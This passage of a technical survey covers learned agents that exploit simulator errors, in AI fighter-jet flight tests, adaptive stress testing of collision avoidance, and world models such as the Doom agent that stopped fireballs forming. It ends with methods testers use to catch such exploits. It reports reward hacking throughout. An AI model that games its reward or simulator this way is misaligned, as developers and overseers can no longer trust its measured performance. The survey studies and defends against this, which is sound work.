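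Kohler gives no win rate, number of fights or count of valid shots, and does not describe how the team decided that a shot had hit. The last omission matters most for judging exploits, because neither aircraft could actually fire at the other and a computer or a person had to decide which shots would have hit. If the team used a gun model with the same faults as the simulator's, an agent could exploit it as easily in a real aircraft as in a simulated one. A successful flight would then show that the aircraft could perform the manoeuvre, but not that the manoeuvre would work in combat.

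DARPA's 2026 announcement describes the flights as proof that an AI agent could fly a fighter in a dogfight, which is a weaker claim than that it could win. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reports that Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the X-62A on 2 May 2024 while the AI pursued a crewed jet. The ride showed official confidence in the aircraft's safety, but one flight provides little evidence about the agent's tactics.

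### Flight tests in 2025 and 2026

| Test | Amount of flying made public | Opponent or threat |
|---|---|---|
| X-62A, December 2022 | 12 flights | Simulated aircraft |
| X-62A, 2023 | 21 flights, possibly including some from 2022 | F-16s with human pilots |
| X-62A, Have Remy, 2025 | More than 100 test points | Simulated missile |
| X-62A, Have Heat, April 2026 | 27 intercepts in 8 flights | A real T-38 jet |
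| VENOM F-16, summer 2026 | Not given | Not given |

The Have Remy project tested whether an agent could evade a missile. Students at the Test Pilot School worked with Skunk Works, Lockheed's advanced development division, which trained the agent in hours on billions of simulated missions. According to Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026), the students tried the agent in a detailed F-16 simulator and then flew it at more than 100 test points, or planned test conditions. The company reports "robust sim-to-real transfer", meaning the agent behaved in the air as it had in simulation.

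Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) describes flight tests in which the aircraft received a simulated warning of a missile launched from the ground. Because the aircraft was real but the missile was not, the tests could reveal errors in the simulator's model of the aircraft, such as a turn that was too tight or a control that responded too quickly, but not errors in its model of the missile. If the simulated missile lost speed too soon, an agent that had learned to exploit this error would perform the same escape in the air, and the missile would miss again.

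Two of Lockheed's tools could still help testers find exploits. One monitors how closely an agent's behaviour in flight matches its behaviour in simulation. A sudden mismatch would suggest that the agent had relied on something in the simulator that the real aircraft lacked. The other recreates a flight in the simulator so that engineers can look for the cause of a mismatch and test a correction within hours. Both tools need measurements from a real flight, so they are of little use for checking a missile that was only simulated.

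The flights also showed how the agent's maneuvers affect people on board, which simulated missions can easily leave out. James Wang, an Air Force lieutenant who rode in the front seat while the agent dodged, described the ride to Aerospace America as "extremely nauseating". Training gives an agent no incentive to spare the people on board unless the reward accounts for them. This doesn't matter in an uncrewed aircraft, but it would if the agent were meant to represent a human enemy.

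In another series of Lockheed flights, an agent faced a virtual opponent in eight situations per flight. In some, it had to guide its own missile or defeat an incoming one. The team saw "clean sim-to-real transfer" and thought the agent appeared decisive, according to Defense Advancement's *AI-Powered Flight Tests for Air-to-Air Missions*. An agent that exploits a simulator fault can look just as decisive, so apparent decisiveness is weak evidence that the agent's tactics were sound.

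The tests of April 2026 removed a different advantage of earlier agents, which had received their target's position as simulated data. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that in Have Heat, the X-62A carried an infrared sensor that detected a real aircraft by its heat, and the agent used the sensor's live data to steer towards it. Such a sensor measures direction well but does not measure distance directly, so an agent that relied on the exact range would have trouble. A parallel project, Have Holidays, tested stricter safety rules to keep an agent within limits set by its operators.

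Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts of a T-38 training jet in eight flights, apparently the same flights as Have Heat. The company calls the intercepts successful but does not say whether any attempts failed. Even if none did, 27 successes would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 10%. The flights are still the best public evidence that a learned air-combat agent can work without perfect information about its target. The agent's task was to reach a good position for an attack, so the flights did not test whether a missile fired from there would have hit.

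## Learned adversaries that test collision avoidance with implausible behaviour

Engineers train some adversaries solely to make another system fail, often a collision-avoidance system. These adversaries tend to succeed through behaviour that is physically possible but so unlikely that testers learn little about the system from the failure.

The usual method is adaptive stress testing, which Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) set out in *Adaptive Stress Testing*. A reinforcement-learning agent controls "disturbances" (things the system under test does not control, such as other traffic, pedestrians, wind or errors in sensor readings). The agent earns a reward if the system fails, for example by letting two aircraft nearly collide.

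An adversary rewarded only for failures can easily cause them by behaving implausibly. Lee and colleagues point out that an oncoming car can always swerve into another car's lane too late for anyone to react. A simulated pedestrian can run into the side of a passing car. An adversary that controls sensor noise can make ten consecutive readings each at least three standard deviations too high, which would happen by chance in about one of every 5 × 10²⁸ sets of ten readings.

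The physics in such a crash may be perfectly accurate. The fault is in the reward, which counts every crash equally, however unlikely.

### Rewarding the most likely path to failure

Lee and colleagues' remedy is to make unlikely disturbances costly. Let xₜ be the disturbance at step t, sₜ the state of the simulated world, and p(xₜ | sₜ) the probability density of that disturbance under a model of ordinary behaviour. The adversary's total reward is

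G = Σ log p(xₜ | sₜ) + R_E if the system fails, or
G = Σ log p(xₜ | sₜ) − d if it does not,

where R_E is a large bonus and d is the distance by which the simulation missed a failure. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so the first term measures how likely the whole sequence is. With a large enough bonus, the adversary does best by finding a failure and then looking for the most likely way to reach it.

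For a normally distributed disturbance, log p equals a constant minus M²/2, where M is the number of standard deviations from the expected value. Suppose a car measures a pedestrian's position several times as it approaches a crossing, and each measurement error has a standard deviation of 10 cm. If the errors add up to 60 cm, the car brakes too late and crashes. The adversary could cause the crash with one error of 60 cm or with six errors of 10 cm in the same direction. The large error lowers log p by 6²/2 = 18, while the six small ones lower it by 6 × 1²/2 = 3. The difference of 15 makes the six small errors e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million, times as likely as the large one.

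This result depends on squaring M. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) subtracts log(1 + M) at each step as a stand-in for the likelihood. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) subtracts M. In the example, these substitutes change which crash gives the adversary the most reward.

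| Penalty at each step | One 60 cm error | Six 10 cm errors | Preferred crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| M²/2, from the likelihood | 18 | 3 | Six small errors |
| M | 6 | 6 | Neither |
| log(1 + M) | 1.9 | 4.2 | One large error |

An adversary with the last penalty would report the far less likely crash as its best find.

Even with the right formula, the likelihood of one path differs from the probability of a crash, which covers every path that ends in one. If the car takes six readings and crashes whenever their errors add up to 60 cm or more, it will crash in about 0.7% of approaches, through many different combinations of errors. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) therefore treat finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as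 separate tasks. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure.

### Near-collisions with ACAS X

Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, the intended replacement for an older system called TCAS. ACAS X warns pilots of a possible collision 20 to 40 seconds ahead and tells them whether to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied the prototypes as compiled software with its internal state hidden, so the adversary chose the seeds for the simulator's random numbers and could return to any earlier moment by replaying the same seeds.

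The random numbers determined how the simulated pilots flew when they were not following an advisory. A statistical model fitted to radar recordings of US air traffic supplied the likelihood of each manoeuvre. Pilots obeyed a first advisory after five seconds and later ones after three. A failure was a "near mid-air collision", in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

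The adversary found a failure from 18 of 100 starting positions with two aircraft, and from 25 of 100 with three. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, ordinary random simulation found no failures. The adversary's results measure how often the search succeeded, not how often aircraft would collide.

Many of the failures needed unlucky timing, such as two aircraft crossing in altitude while a pilot was still reacting to an advisory. In others, a pilot flew the opposite way to the advisory before complying, or an aircraft in level flight suddenly accelerated up or down towards another that was about to pass. Lee and colleagues consider these sudden manoeuvres even rarer than their model's likelihood term implied, because the simulator left out the effect of an earlier alert that real pilots receive about nearby traffic.

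Designers could make ACAS X intervene earlier to prevent these cases, but it would then issue more unnecessary alerts on ordinary flights. The hide-and-seek agents that locked up every box faced a similar trade-off.

The most useful discovery came from encounters with three aircraft. The system coordinates aircraft in pairs, telling one to climb and the other to descend. In rare cases all three received conflicting messages, followed the same instruction and gained no vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew of the problem, and they and the TCAS developers were working on it.

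The team also ran two simulators in parallel, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS, and rewarded the adversary for failures that occurred with only one system. The adversary searched from 2,700 starting positions. It found cases where only ACAS X failed from 10 of them, and cases where only TCAS failed from 22. This agrees with much larger random simulations, in which ACAS X reduced the probability of a near-collision by 17% to 54%.

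Likely disturbances can still lead to failures that depend on a simulator error. Lee and colleagues moved their aircraft forward in one-second steps with Euler's method, as Sims did with his swimming creatures. In one failure, an aircraft climbing at more than 80 feet per second was told to level off. If the simulator computes each new altitude from the speed at the start of the second, as the simplest version of the method does, it puts an aircraft levelling off from that climb about 40 feet too high, which is a large error when the threshold for failure is 100 feet. Rerunning the encounter with shorter steps would show whether the failure depended on this error. The likelihood term doesn't prevent such failures, because climbing and levelling off are ordinary manoeuvres.

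### Crashes that the car could not prevent

Koren and colleagues applied the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour. The adversary controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of their position and speed. The team tried two starting arrangements with one pedestrian and one with two pedestrians.

In two arrangements, the adversary steered a pedestrian towards the car, and the researchers blamed the pedestrian. In the third, the pedestrian started further from the road and walked almost normally. The car hit the pedestrian because its driving software ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road. This was a real weakness, and the researchers suggest making the car monitor the area beyond the kerb. The best path to this crash had a total penalty of 1.7, compared with 62 and 52 for the other two arrangements,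 so the score helped identify the informative failure.

It would help less with a better car, because when a car rarely makes mistakes, the adversary has to cause the crash almost alone. If the software monitored the kerb, that crash would disappear, and the most likely remaining one might be a pedestrian walking into the car.

Corso and colleagues found this in a scene with two cars and two pedestrians. With the usual reward, all 25 failures the search returned happened because a pedestrian moved too close to a car that had already stopped. The researchers proposed two changes and tested them separately.

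One was a rule for assigning blame, based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that would prevent all collisions if everyone obeyed them. The safe distance under these rules depends on speed and braking power. With the values that Corso and colleagues chose, a car travelling at 25 miles per hour needs v²/2a, or about 9 metres, to stop for a pedestrian standing in its path. A car that is closer than this and does not brake hard enough is driving improperly.

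Let f be the fraction of time steps in which the car drives improperly. A crash counts as a failure only if

f > f_crit,

where the tester chooses the threshold f_crit. If the simulation ends without such a crash, the adversary receives a large penalty that depends on f. The printed formula makes the penalty larger as f rises, which would discourage the adversary from provoking bad driving, but the explanation beside it implies the opposite sign.

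The team trained one adversary with each reward, using a scene with one pedestrian, and sampled 1,000 sequences from each adversary. The car was not at fault in most crashes found without the blame rule, but with the rule it drove improperly at some point in every recorded crash, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the time. In one example, sensor errors kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it.

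The other change was a bonus for crashes unlike those already found. With this bonus, the search of the two-car scene returned 15 failures caused by a pedestrian, 4 in which the leading car braked too little and 6 in which the second car followed too closely. The bonus addresses a general weakness of searching for the most likely failure. Such searches tend to settle on a single failure and miss the rest, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024).

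### More realistic adversaries in 2025 and 2026

Koren and colleagues modelled pedestrian movement with a normal distribution centred on walking straight ahead. Newer adversaries use models learned from recorded traffic, or explicit limits on what a vehicle can physically do. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, still identifies the central challenge as balancing exposing failures against keeping scenarios plausible.

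*Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvScene, an adversary that adds one vehicle to a traffic scene and chooses only where it starts and where it is going. Ordinary driving policies then control every vehicle. AdvScene receives a reward of 1 if the tested car causes a collision, up to 0.85 for a near miss, 0 for a collision that is not the tested car's fault, and −1 for an invalid scene, such as one in which vehicles overlap at the start. A separate penalty keeps the added vehicle close to what a model trained on recorded traffic would produce.

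The researchers compared AdvScene with recorded scenes and with SceneControl, a generator they set to place the other vehicle within 10 metres of the tested car. The table gives averages over 12 combinations of driving policies.

| Source of the starting scene | Scenes with a collision | Scenes where the tested car was at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 1.34% | 0.15% |
| SceneControl | 9.07% | 0.87% |
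| AdvScene before reinforcement learning | 2.46% | 0.38% |
| AdvScene after reinforcement learning | 4.20% | 0.97% |

A tester who counted all collisions would rate SceneControl more than twice as effective as AdvScene, although the two exposed about the same number of faults in the tested car. The measure of fault is also crude, because Wu and colleagues blame the tested car whenever its front edge hits something while the car is moving faster than 0.5 metres per second. Under that rule, the car would be at fault for hitting a vehicle that had just cut in and braked, so an adversary could learn to exploit the rule. Wu and colleagues also found that the failures were mostly specific to one driving policy and did not carry over to policies that AdvScene had not trained against.

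Whether a crash was avoidable is separate from who was to blame. *FREA* (2024) limits the adversary to situations from which the tested car could still escape. In *ScenePilot*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) object that this limit depends on the tested car's own abilities, and instead look for crashes that a car could physically have avoided. At each step, their method uses distances, speeds and maximum acceleration to estimate whether braking and steering could still prevent a collision. Training pushes the adversary to make the situation escapable again if a collision is unavoidable or soon will be, and to increase the danger otherwise.

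ScenePilot caused collisions in 89.3% of runs, compared with 83.1% for the best of seven earlier generators. But the tested drivers were weak, and each received only four numbers: the distance to the next point on its route, its speed, its rate of turn and whether there was a vehicle in front. In another experiment, which included more capable drivers, three of the seven drivers crashed in only 11% to 16% of ScenePilot's scenarios. The standard for an avoidable crash also favours the adversary, because it assumes that vehicles react instantly and brake as hard as possible.

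Ruan and colleagues then retrained a driver on ScenePilot's scenarios. On routes not used in the retraining, its collision rate fell from 85.4% to 7.2%. This is good evidence that many of the original crashes came from weaknesses in the driver, because training cannot prevent an unavoidable crash. The retraining and the test used the same simulator, so simulation optimization bias may have inflated the improvement.

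Sitorus and colleagues use adaptive stress testing on ships. Their adversary steers several vessels at once towards a ship with automatic collision avoidance, and its reward discourages abrupt changes of course. The adversary remembers earlier observations because companies that supply parts of a ship's simulator often hide how those parts work.

### When the adversary represents an enemy

A model of ordinary behaviour predicts deliberate attacks poorly. A sudden climb into another aircraft's path is a negligible risk in civil airspace, but a serious one if the pilot intends to ram. At the pedestrian crossing, someone who can feed false readings to the car can produce one error of 60 cm as easily as six of 10 cm. The likelihood term would steer the adversary away from both the ramming and the single large error. The problem also arises without an attacker. *SaFeR* (2026) points out that traffic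 generators built for realism produce too few dangerous events for safety testing.

Testers can apply the likelihood term only to things that nobody chooses. If weather, ordinary sensor noise and enemy manoeuvres are independent, log p is a sum with a separate part for each. A tester can keep the parts for weather and noise and remove the part for the enemy, which can then do anything its equipment allows. If the enemy can jam a sensor, the errors from jamming count as the enemy's choices.

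Testers could also fit the model to hostile behaviour. *RCG* (2025) similarly bases its driving adversaries on real crashes, because earlier ones that simply tried to get close to a collision often behaved unrealistically. But armed forces have far fewer recordings of enemy attacks than road authorities have of crashes, and an enemy can change tactics once it knows what the defender expects.

Physical limits like those in ScenePilot suit an enemy better, because a hostile pilot must obey the laws of motion but not the habits of air traffic. The requirement that the defender could have escaped is less suitable, because developers need to know if their aircraft can't survive once a missile comes within a certain distance, so that they can train it to turn away earlier.

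Removing the likelihood term also has a drawback, because it lets the adversary search far from the ordinary behaviour that engineers can most easily check a simulator against. Testers could run the search with and without the term and compare the results. A failure that appears only without it could be an attack a real enemy would use or an error in the simulator, and testers would have to examine the simulator to find out which.

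## Exploits in simulators that are themselves learned

A learned simulator, often called a world model, is a neural network that developers train on recordings to predict what happens next. Engineers who suspect an error in one can't look for a faulty line of code, as they could in a hand-written simulator.

Each recorded step consists of a state sₜ, the agent's action aₜ and the state that followed, sₜ₊₁. Training adjusts the network so that its prediction f(sₜ, aₜ) is, on average, as close as possible to the recorded sₜ₊₁. To simulate, developers give the network a starting state and then feed each prediction back in as the next state, so small errors can build up.

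Training minimises the network's average error, so it can leave large errors in rare situations. Suppose one kind of situation makes up 1 in 10,000 recorded steps. If the network's error there is 100 times its usual size, the average rises by only about 1%. But a policy that trains inside the network can spend all its time in that situation if the error earns it reward.

Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, warns that learned simulators can be "pathologically incorrect" outside their training data. Hand-written physics has errors too, but a formula for drag usually gives a sensible answer at a speed nobody has tested, and a learned network has no such formula.

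### Fireballs that never formed

In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent entirely inside a learned copy of a level from the video game Doom. Monsters across a room shoot fireballs, and the agent moves sideways to dodge them. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). An average of 750 counts as solving the level.

The researchers first recorded 10,000 games of random play. One network learned to compress each picture into 64 numbers. A second network, the simulator, kept a running memory of the game, called its hidden state. It used this memory, the current picture and the agent's action to predict the 64 numbers for the next picture and whether the agent would die. The agent had only 1,088 weights, which an evolutionary algorithm adjusted to make it survive longer in the simulator.

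In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from firing in some games. If a fireball did begin to form, the agent could move in a way that made the fireball vanish. Neither is possible in the real game.

Ha and Schmidhuber blame the exploit on the agent's access to the simulator's entire hidden state, which they compare to letting a player read the game engine's memory. The hidden state determines what the simulator predicts next, including whether a fireball forms, and the agent's action affects the next hidden state. The agent could therefore detect a coming fireball and move in a way that kept the simulator from producing it. The same access was useful for legitimate play in a car-racing game, where an agent that received the hidden state scored 906 and one that received only the compressed picture scored 632.

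To make the simulator harder to exploit, the researchers added randomness. Their simulator assigns probabilities to several possible futures, and a setting called temperature, τ, controls how randomly it picks among them. In the usual method, it raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a monster has a 5% chance of firing at τ = 1, the chance rises to 9% at τ = 1.3 and falls to 0.3% at τ = 0.5 and about one in six trillion at τ = 0.1.

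| Temperature during training | Average score in the learned simulator | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| No training (random movement) | – | 210 |

At the lowest temperature, the monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. With nothing to dodge, the agent learned nothing useful, so it did slightly worse in the real game than random movement. A developer who chose among the five agents by simulator score would have picked the one that did worst in the real game.

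At higher temperatures, a monster could fire even after the agent had steered the hidden state towards one where firing was unlikely. A movement that prevented a fireball in one simulated game could therefore fail in the next, while dodging kept working. Too much randomness made the simulated game too hard to learn from, so the score in the real game fell again at a temperature of 1.30. The researchers could find the best temperature because they had the real game to test in, whereas developers of a combat simulator have no real war to test in.

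### A walking robot and a recording without falls

Randomness cannot make up for events missing from the recordings. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) studies a published simulator for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. One network predicts, 50 times a second, 45 numbers that describe the robot's body, based on its recent movements and the commands to its 12 joints. A second network predicts whether the robot has fallen. The only recording the original researchers released contains 200 seconds of simulated trotting, in which the robot never falls.

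Singh rebuilt the simulator, trained it on this recording and trained walking policies inside it, then tested those policies in a separate, hand-written physics model. The original researchers' policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes in that model, so the test was not unreasonably hard.

Policies trained in three rebuilt learned simulators fell in all 80 test episodes, although they had fallen in at most one of 512 episodes (0.2%) inside those simulators. They had also earned more simulated reward (3.8 to 5.1) than a policy trained in the original researchers' released simulator (2.1), but that policy fell in only 10% of its test episodes.

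The network that predicted falls had no examples of falls to learn from. Even when it received the true movements before a real fall, it predicted a fall that was due within 0.2 seconds in at most 12% of cases. The failed policies' simulated states and commands were also 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded data as those of the original researchers' policy.

The usual accuracy check would not have caught this. Developers compare the simulator's predictions with a part of the recording they held back. Here that part also contained only flawless trotting, so a simulator could pass the check and still be wrong about every stumble.

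Singh compared networks trained on their own predictions with networks trained on the true previous state at every step. The networks trained on true states had about 10% less error one step ahead, but twice as much after 100 steps. Policy training runs the simulator for that long, which is two seconds.

Better accuracy over longer stretches did not guarantee a usable simulator either. Singh trained another simulator on 6 million steps from the physics model, including movements by policies that fell. With longer training, it predicted new physics data 1, 8 and 100 steps ahead more accurately than the released simulator did. But the original researchers' policy fell in 39% of episodes inside it, and in none inside the released one. Singh also gave 18 copies of the released simulator a little extra training on physics data. All 18 became more accurate 1 and 8 steps ahead, yet 13 produced policies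 that failed to walk.

The audit tested one robot with one gait and used no hardware, and Singh attributes some failures to design mistakes in the larger simulators. The three rebuilt simulators had only about 0.1% of the data the original researchers reported using. The released simulator produced walking policies, although they fell in 37% of episodes in a later test, so the method can work when the data are good enough. The audit is still strong evidence that a simulator's accuracy on recordings poorly predicts what a policy will learn.

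### Why an uncertainty penalty did not fix it

Subtracting uncertainty from the reward, as in the earlier example of two missile shots, requires a way to measure it. Developers can train several predictors, measure how much these disagree, and change the reward from r to

r − λu,

where u is the disagreement and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The second published version of the ANYmal simulator does this with five predictors, while the three rebuilt simulators had one predictor and no penalty. When Singh added the other predictors and the penalty, but kept the same recording, one policy stood still and another fell in every test episode.

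The five predictors could easily agree on a wrong answer, because all had learned from a recording without falls and each shared 89% of its parameters with the others. Singh also found that in the released simulator, disagreement was a good guide to which predictions were worse, but not to how wrong they were. For the disagreement to cover about 68% of outcomes, as a correct standard deviation does, Singh had to multiply it by 6.6 one step ahead and by 31 after 100 steps, so no single value of λ can correct for both.

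A penalty that is too strong causes a different failure. An episode of T steps earns roughly T(r − λu), so if λu is larger than r, every extra step lowers the total reward and the policy does best by ending the episode at once. This happened in the simulator trained on 6 million steps, where the predictors disagreed more than in the released one. Episodes shrank from 228 steps to one as the policy trained.

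### Video models of roads and robots

The largest learned simulators now generate video of what a car's or robot's cameras would record after each action. Waymo (2026) trains and tests its driverless cars with one built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a huge collection of videos. Waymo's simulator also generates data for lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Engineers can use it to simulate events that Waymo's cars have never recorded, such as meeting a tornado or an elephant, but they then have no recordings of their own to check the scenes against. A realistic picture of an elephant is little evidence that the simulated animal moves or reflects laser light as a real one would.

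*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) reports that policies trained in learned simulators could steer real cars as part of a driver-assistance product. More developers can now try this approach because NVIDIA (2026) published open models for interactive world simulation in November.

*Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* distinguishes models used to train one policy from those reused for testing and other purposes. If developers train and test a policy in the same model, the policy can pass the test with an exploit it learned in training. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports safer driving in 1,000 test scenes after reinforcement learning in a learned simulator. But the test scenes apparently ran in the same kind of learned simulator, so the result is weak evidence of safer driving on real roads.

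Driving recordings have the same gap as the ANYmal recording, because they rarely end in a crash. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested whether two existing models, Vista and GEM, could continue footage of 100 real accidents. Each model received one image and the car's actual path. Starting half a second before impact, Vista predicted a crash in 9% of cases and GEM in 12%. In their other videos, vehicles vanished or changed speed, or the car left its given path. A new model that had also trained on accident videos predicted 86% of the crashes, but it also predicted a crash in 8% of similar clips without one, compared with 2% for the older models.

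The researchers then used Vista and the new model to choose between braking and driving on, with images from a real van approaching a pedestrian dummy. While the dummy was crossing, the software chose to brake in 30% of decisions with Vista and in all of them with the new model. The software compared only two options, and a policy that trained for millions of steps in Vista would have much more opportunity to learn that driving at pedestrians is safe.

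Robots learn mostly from recordings of successful attempts. 爱范儿's *机器人运动会散场后，自变量给机器人建了一座虚拟训练场* (2026), a Chinese article about a new robot simulator called WALL-SS, explains that if objects in the recordings nearly always rise after the gripper closes, the model can learn that closing the gripper is enough to lift them. The article adds that policies that do well in WALL-SS often do well on real robots too. This agreement is encouraging, but it may not last once policies train against the simulator and begin to find its errors.

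*Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest recent exploits. The task was for a humanoid robot to grasp a box by its handle and lift it. Inside the video model, one policy moved the hand into a lifting pose, and the box teleported into its grasp. In another case, the hand stayed at a distance and the box slid towards it. These policies worked from the generated images and did not read the video model's hidden state. Hiding that state, as Ha and Schmidhuber's explanation might suggest, is therefore not enough to prevent exploits.

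Amigo and colleagues ran the exploiting policies on the real robot and trained the model further on recordings of what happened. They did this seven times, adding 4.4 hours of recordings to the original 16.5, which suggests that other exploits remained after one was corrected. A policy trained in the final model lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts.

*PlayWorld* (2026) describes several runs in which robot policies partly collapsed into actions that earned high reward in the model but were useless or nonsensical in reality, which it calls "world model hacking". It also found that policies could still improve as long as false predictions did not dominate their training. *WoVR* (2026) tries to limit the damage by controlling how training uses the model, and *HaWMPO* (2026) by penalising actions for which the predicted video goes badly wrong. *HaWMPO*'s approach depends on recognising bad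 predictions, and the predictors in the ANYmal simulator could do this only partly.

### Learned models of weapons and sensors

None of these cases involves a weapon, but contractors in DARPA's AIR programme are applying machine learning to weapon and sensor models. Lockheed is building "surrogate models", fast approximations of more detailed ones, according to *Lockheed Lands $4.6M AI DARPA Contract*. BAE Systems will also use machine learning to capture the physics of aerial manoeuvres, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Reinforcement (AIR) program to advance autonomous air combat*.

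Recordings of real weapons are likely to have gaps like those in the driving and robot data. Live missile firings are expensive and therefore few, and tests meant to show that a missile works may not include the evasive maneuvers that are hardest to counter. Similarly, a radar's log of tracked aircraft leaves out those it never detected. A model trained on such data would predict too few misses and lost targets. A learned opponent could exploit this by firing from too far away or by relying on a radar lock that a real target would break. Engineers therefore need recordings of misses, broken locks and jamming, but they may have none of an enemy's newest jammer.

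A surrogate trained on a detailed simulator avoids part of this problem, because engineers can generate as many misses as they need. They can also take the attacks an opponent uses most and rerun them in the detailed simulator to see whether they still work. But the surrogate will also learn any errors in the detailed simulator, and rerunning attacks there cannot reveal them.

Weapon models also need realistic randomness. If a model always returns the most likely outcome, a missile with a 40% chance of hitting will always miss, much as the Doom monsters never fired at low temperature. An opponent would learn to ignore such missiles, although in reality it would survive five of them only 8% of the time.

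A policy trained on simulated sensor data may learn to rely on traces of the simulation. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) describes a driving network trained on real camera images that software had altered to show the view from a different position. The software treated the world as flat, so it distorted anything above the road. The network learned to steer by these distortions, which revealed the human driver's path. It scored well in simulation but drove poorly on real roads. This simulator was hand-written, but learned models of radar or infrared sensors could leave similar traces, for example by making decoys look slightly different from aircraft.

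DARPA wants AIR's models to capture uncertainty. In the ANYmal audit, the simulator's estimates of its own error became less reliable within two seconds, and a long-range missile can fly for more than a minute. This suggests that engineers would have to compare predicted and actual errors over the whole flight, including flights against the manoeuvres that trained opponents use most.

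## How testers detect exploits

Testers can look for simulator errors before anyone trains an opponent, watch for signs of an exploit during training, and then study how the finished policy wins. The early checks take little effort and catch obvious mistakes, but testers need a trained policy to find out which errors are worth exploiting.

### Scripted opponents that should lose

The simplest test needs no learning, so it can take an afternoon instead of weeks of training. Testers write a few crude opponents and play them against a competent one. In a dogfight simulator, one crude opponent might fly straight and level, another might circle, and a third might fly straight at the enemy. All three should lose nearly every fight. If the third wins half its fights, the gun or collision rules probably favour head-on attacks.

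Testers can also find simulator errors by examining why a script that should succeed fails. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines RoboTwin, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms. RoboTwin's demonstration scripts are given the exact position of every object, but the script for putting a can in a basket still failed from 22 starting positions. In 16 of those failures, the simulator had thrown the can. RoboTwin skips any starting position where its script fails, so these failures never showed up in a policy's score.

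Scripted tests miss any fault that can be reached only through a plan the script's author didn't think of, such as surfing on boxes.

### Checks on physical limits

Testers can also check invariants at every step, which are relations that must hold whatever the agents do. Invariants for a dogfight simulator might include the following, where h is altitude, v is speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity.

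| Check | Example | Fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | In still air with the engine off, h + v²/2g never rises | Free energy from long time steps or collisions |
| Position | At 300 metres per second and 50 steps per second, an aircraft moves 6 metres per step | Teleporting |
| Turning | At 250 metres per second, a level 9 g turn covers about 20° per second | Turns that the airframe could not survive |
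| Ammunition | A gun with 500 rounds that fires 100 per second is empty after 5 seconds | Unlimited shots |
| Information | While the enemy is outside sensor range, moving it changes nothing the agent observes | Knowledge that no sensor supplied |
| Symmetry | Rotating both starting positions by 90° rotates the whole fight | Hidden dependence on map direction |
| Time step | Halving the step barely changes the flight path | Integration errors |

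The symmetry check works even when nobody knows the right answer. *RoboDx* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing faults in robot software, uses the same idea. If testers shift and rotate a robot's whole mission, its path must shift and rotate by the same amount.

In *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026) measured how well invariants expose errors. They planted 15 faults in simulations of a double pendulum and a two-jointed arm, including wrong masses, a missing term in the equations of motion and swapped sensor readings. On noise-free data, their checks detected all 15 faults and identified the relation each one broke, with no false alarms on two fault-free simulations. A second step correctly identified the faulty parameter in all seven cases that had one. With slight measurement noise, the checks detected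 12 of the 15 faults. An ordinary statistical comparison of paired runs also detected every fault, but could not identify which physical relation had failed.

The two researchers then compared 350 pairs of released versions of 11 widely used training environments and found no change in the physics. They also found that the standard double pendulum uses very long time steps, which make its energy drift so much that an energy check cannot detect a 30% error in a mass. With steps a quarter as long, the check detected errors of 0.1%.

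In one chaotic environment, 13 pairs of versions differed by at most 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ after the first step but ended up far apart. Lockheed's team found that dogfights can also magnify rounding differences, so testers should compare flight paths over the first moments only, or compare win rates over many fights.

Testers also have to choose how much error to allow. *PhysCodeBench* (2026), which grades simulations written by AI systems, allows a 5% error in momentum, free fall and energy. Simulations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, passed about 35% of these checks, and those by a team of AI agents passed 81%. A 5% tolerance may be too generous for a combat simulator, because an opponent can gain far more from a small error by repeating it.

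Invariants are of little use for checking weapons. The AlphaDogfight gun would have failed the ammunition check because it never ran out, but no conservation law determines how much damage a head-on shot should do. Testers can also dismiss a real warning. A momentum check would have flagged the hide-and-seek agents at once, because they pushed themselves along without pushing on anything else. But it would also have flagged ordinary walking, so testers would probably have exempted the agents' own movement, and that exemption would have covered surfing too.

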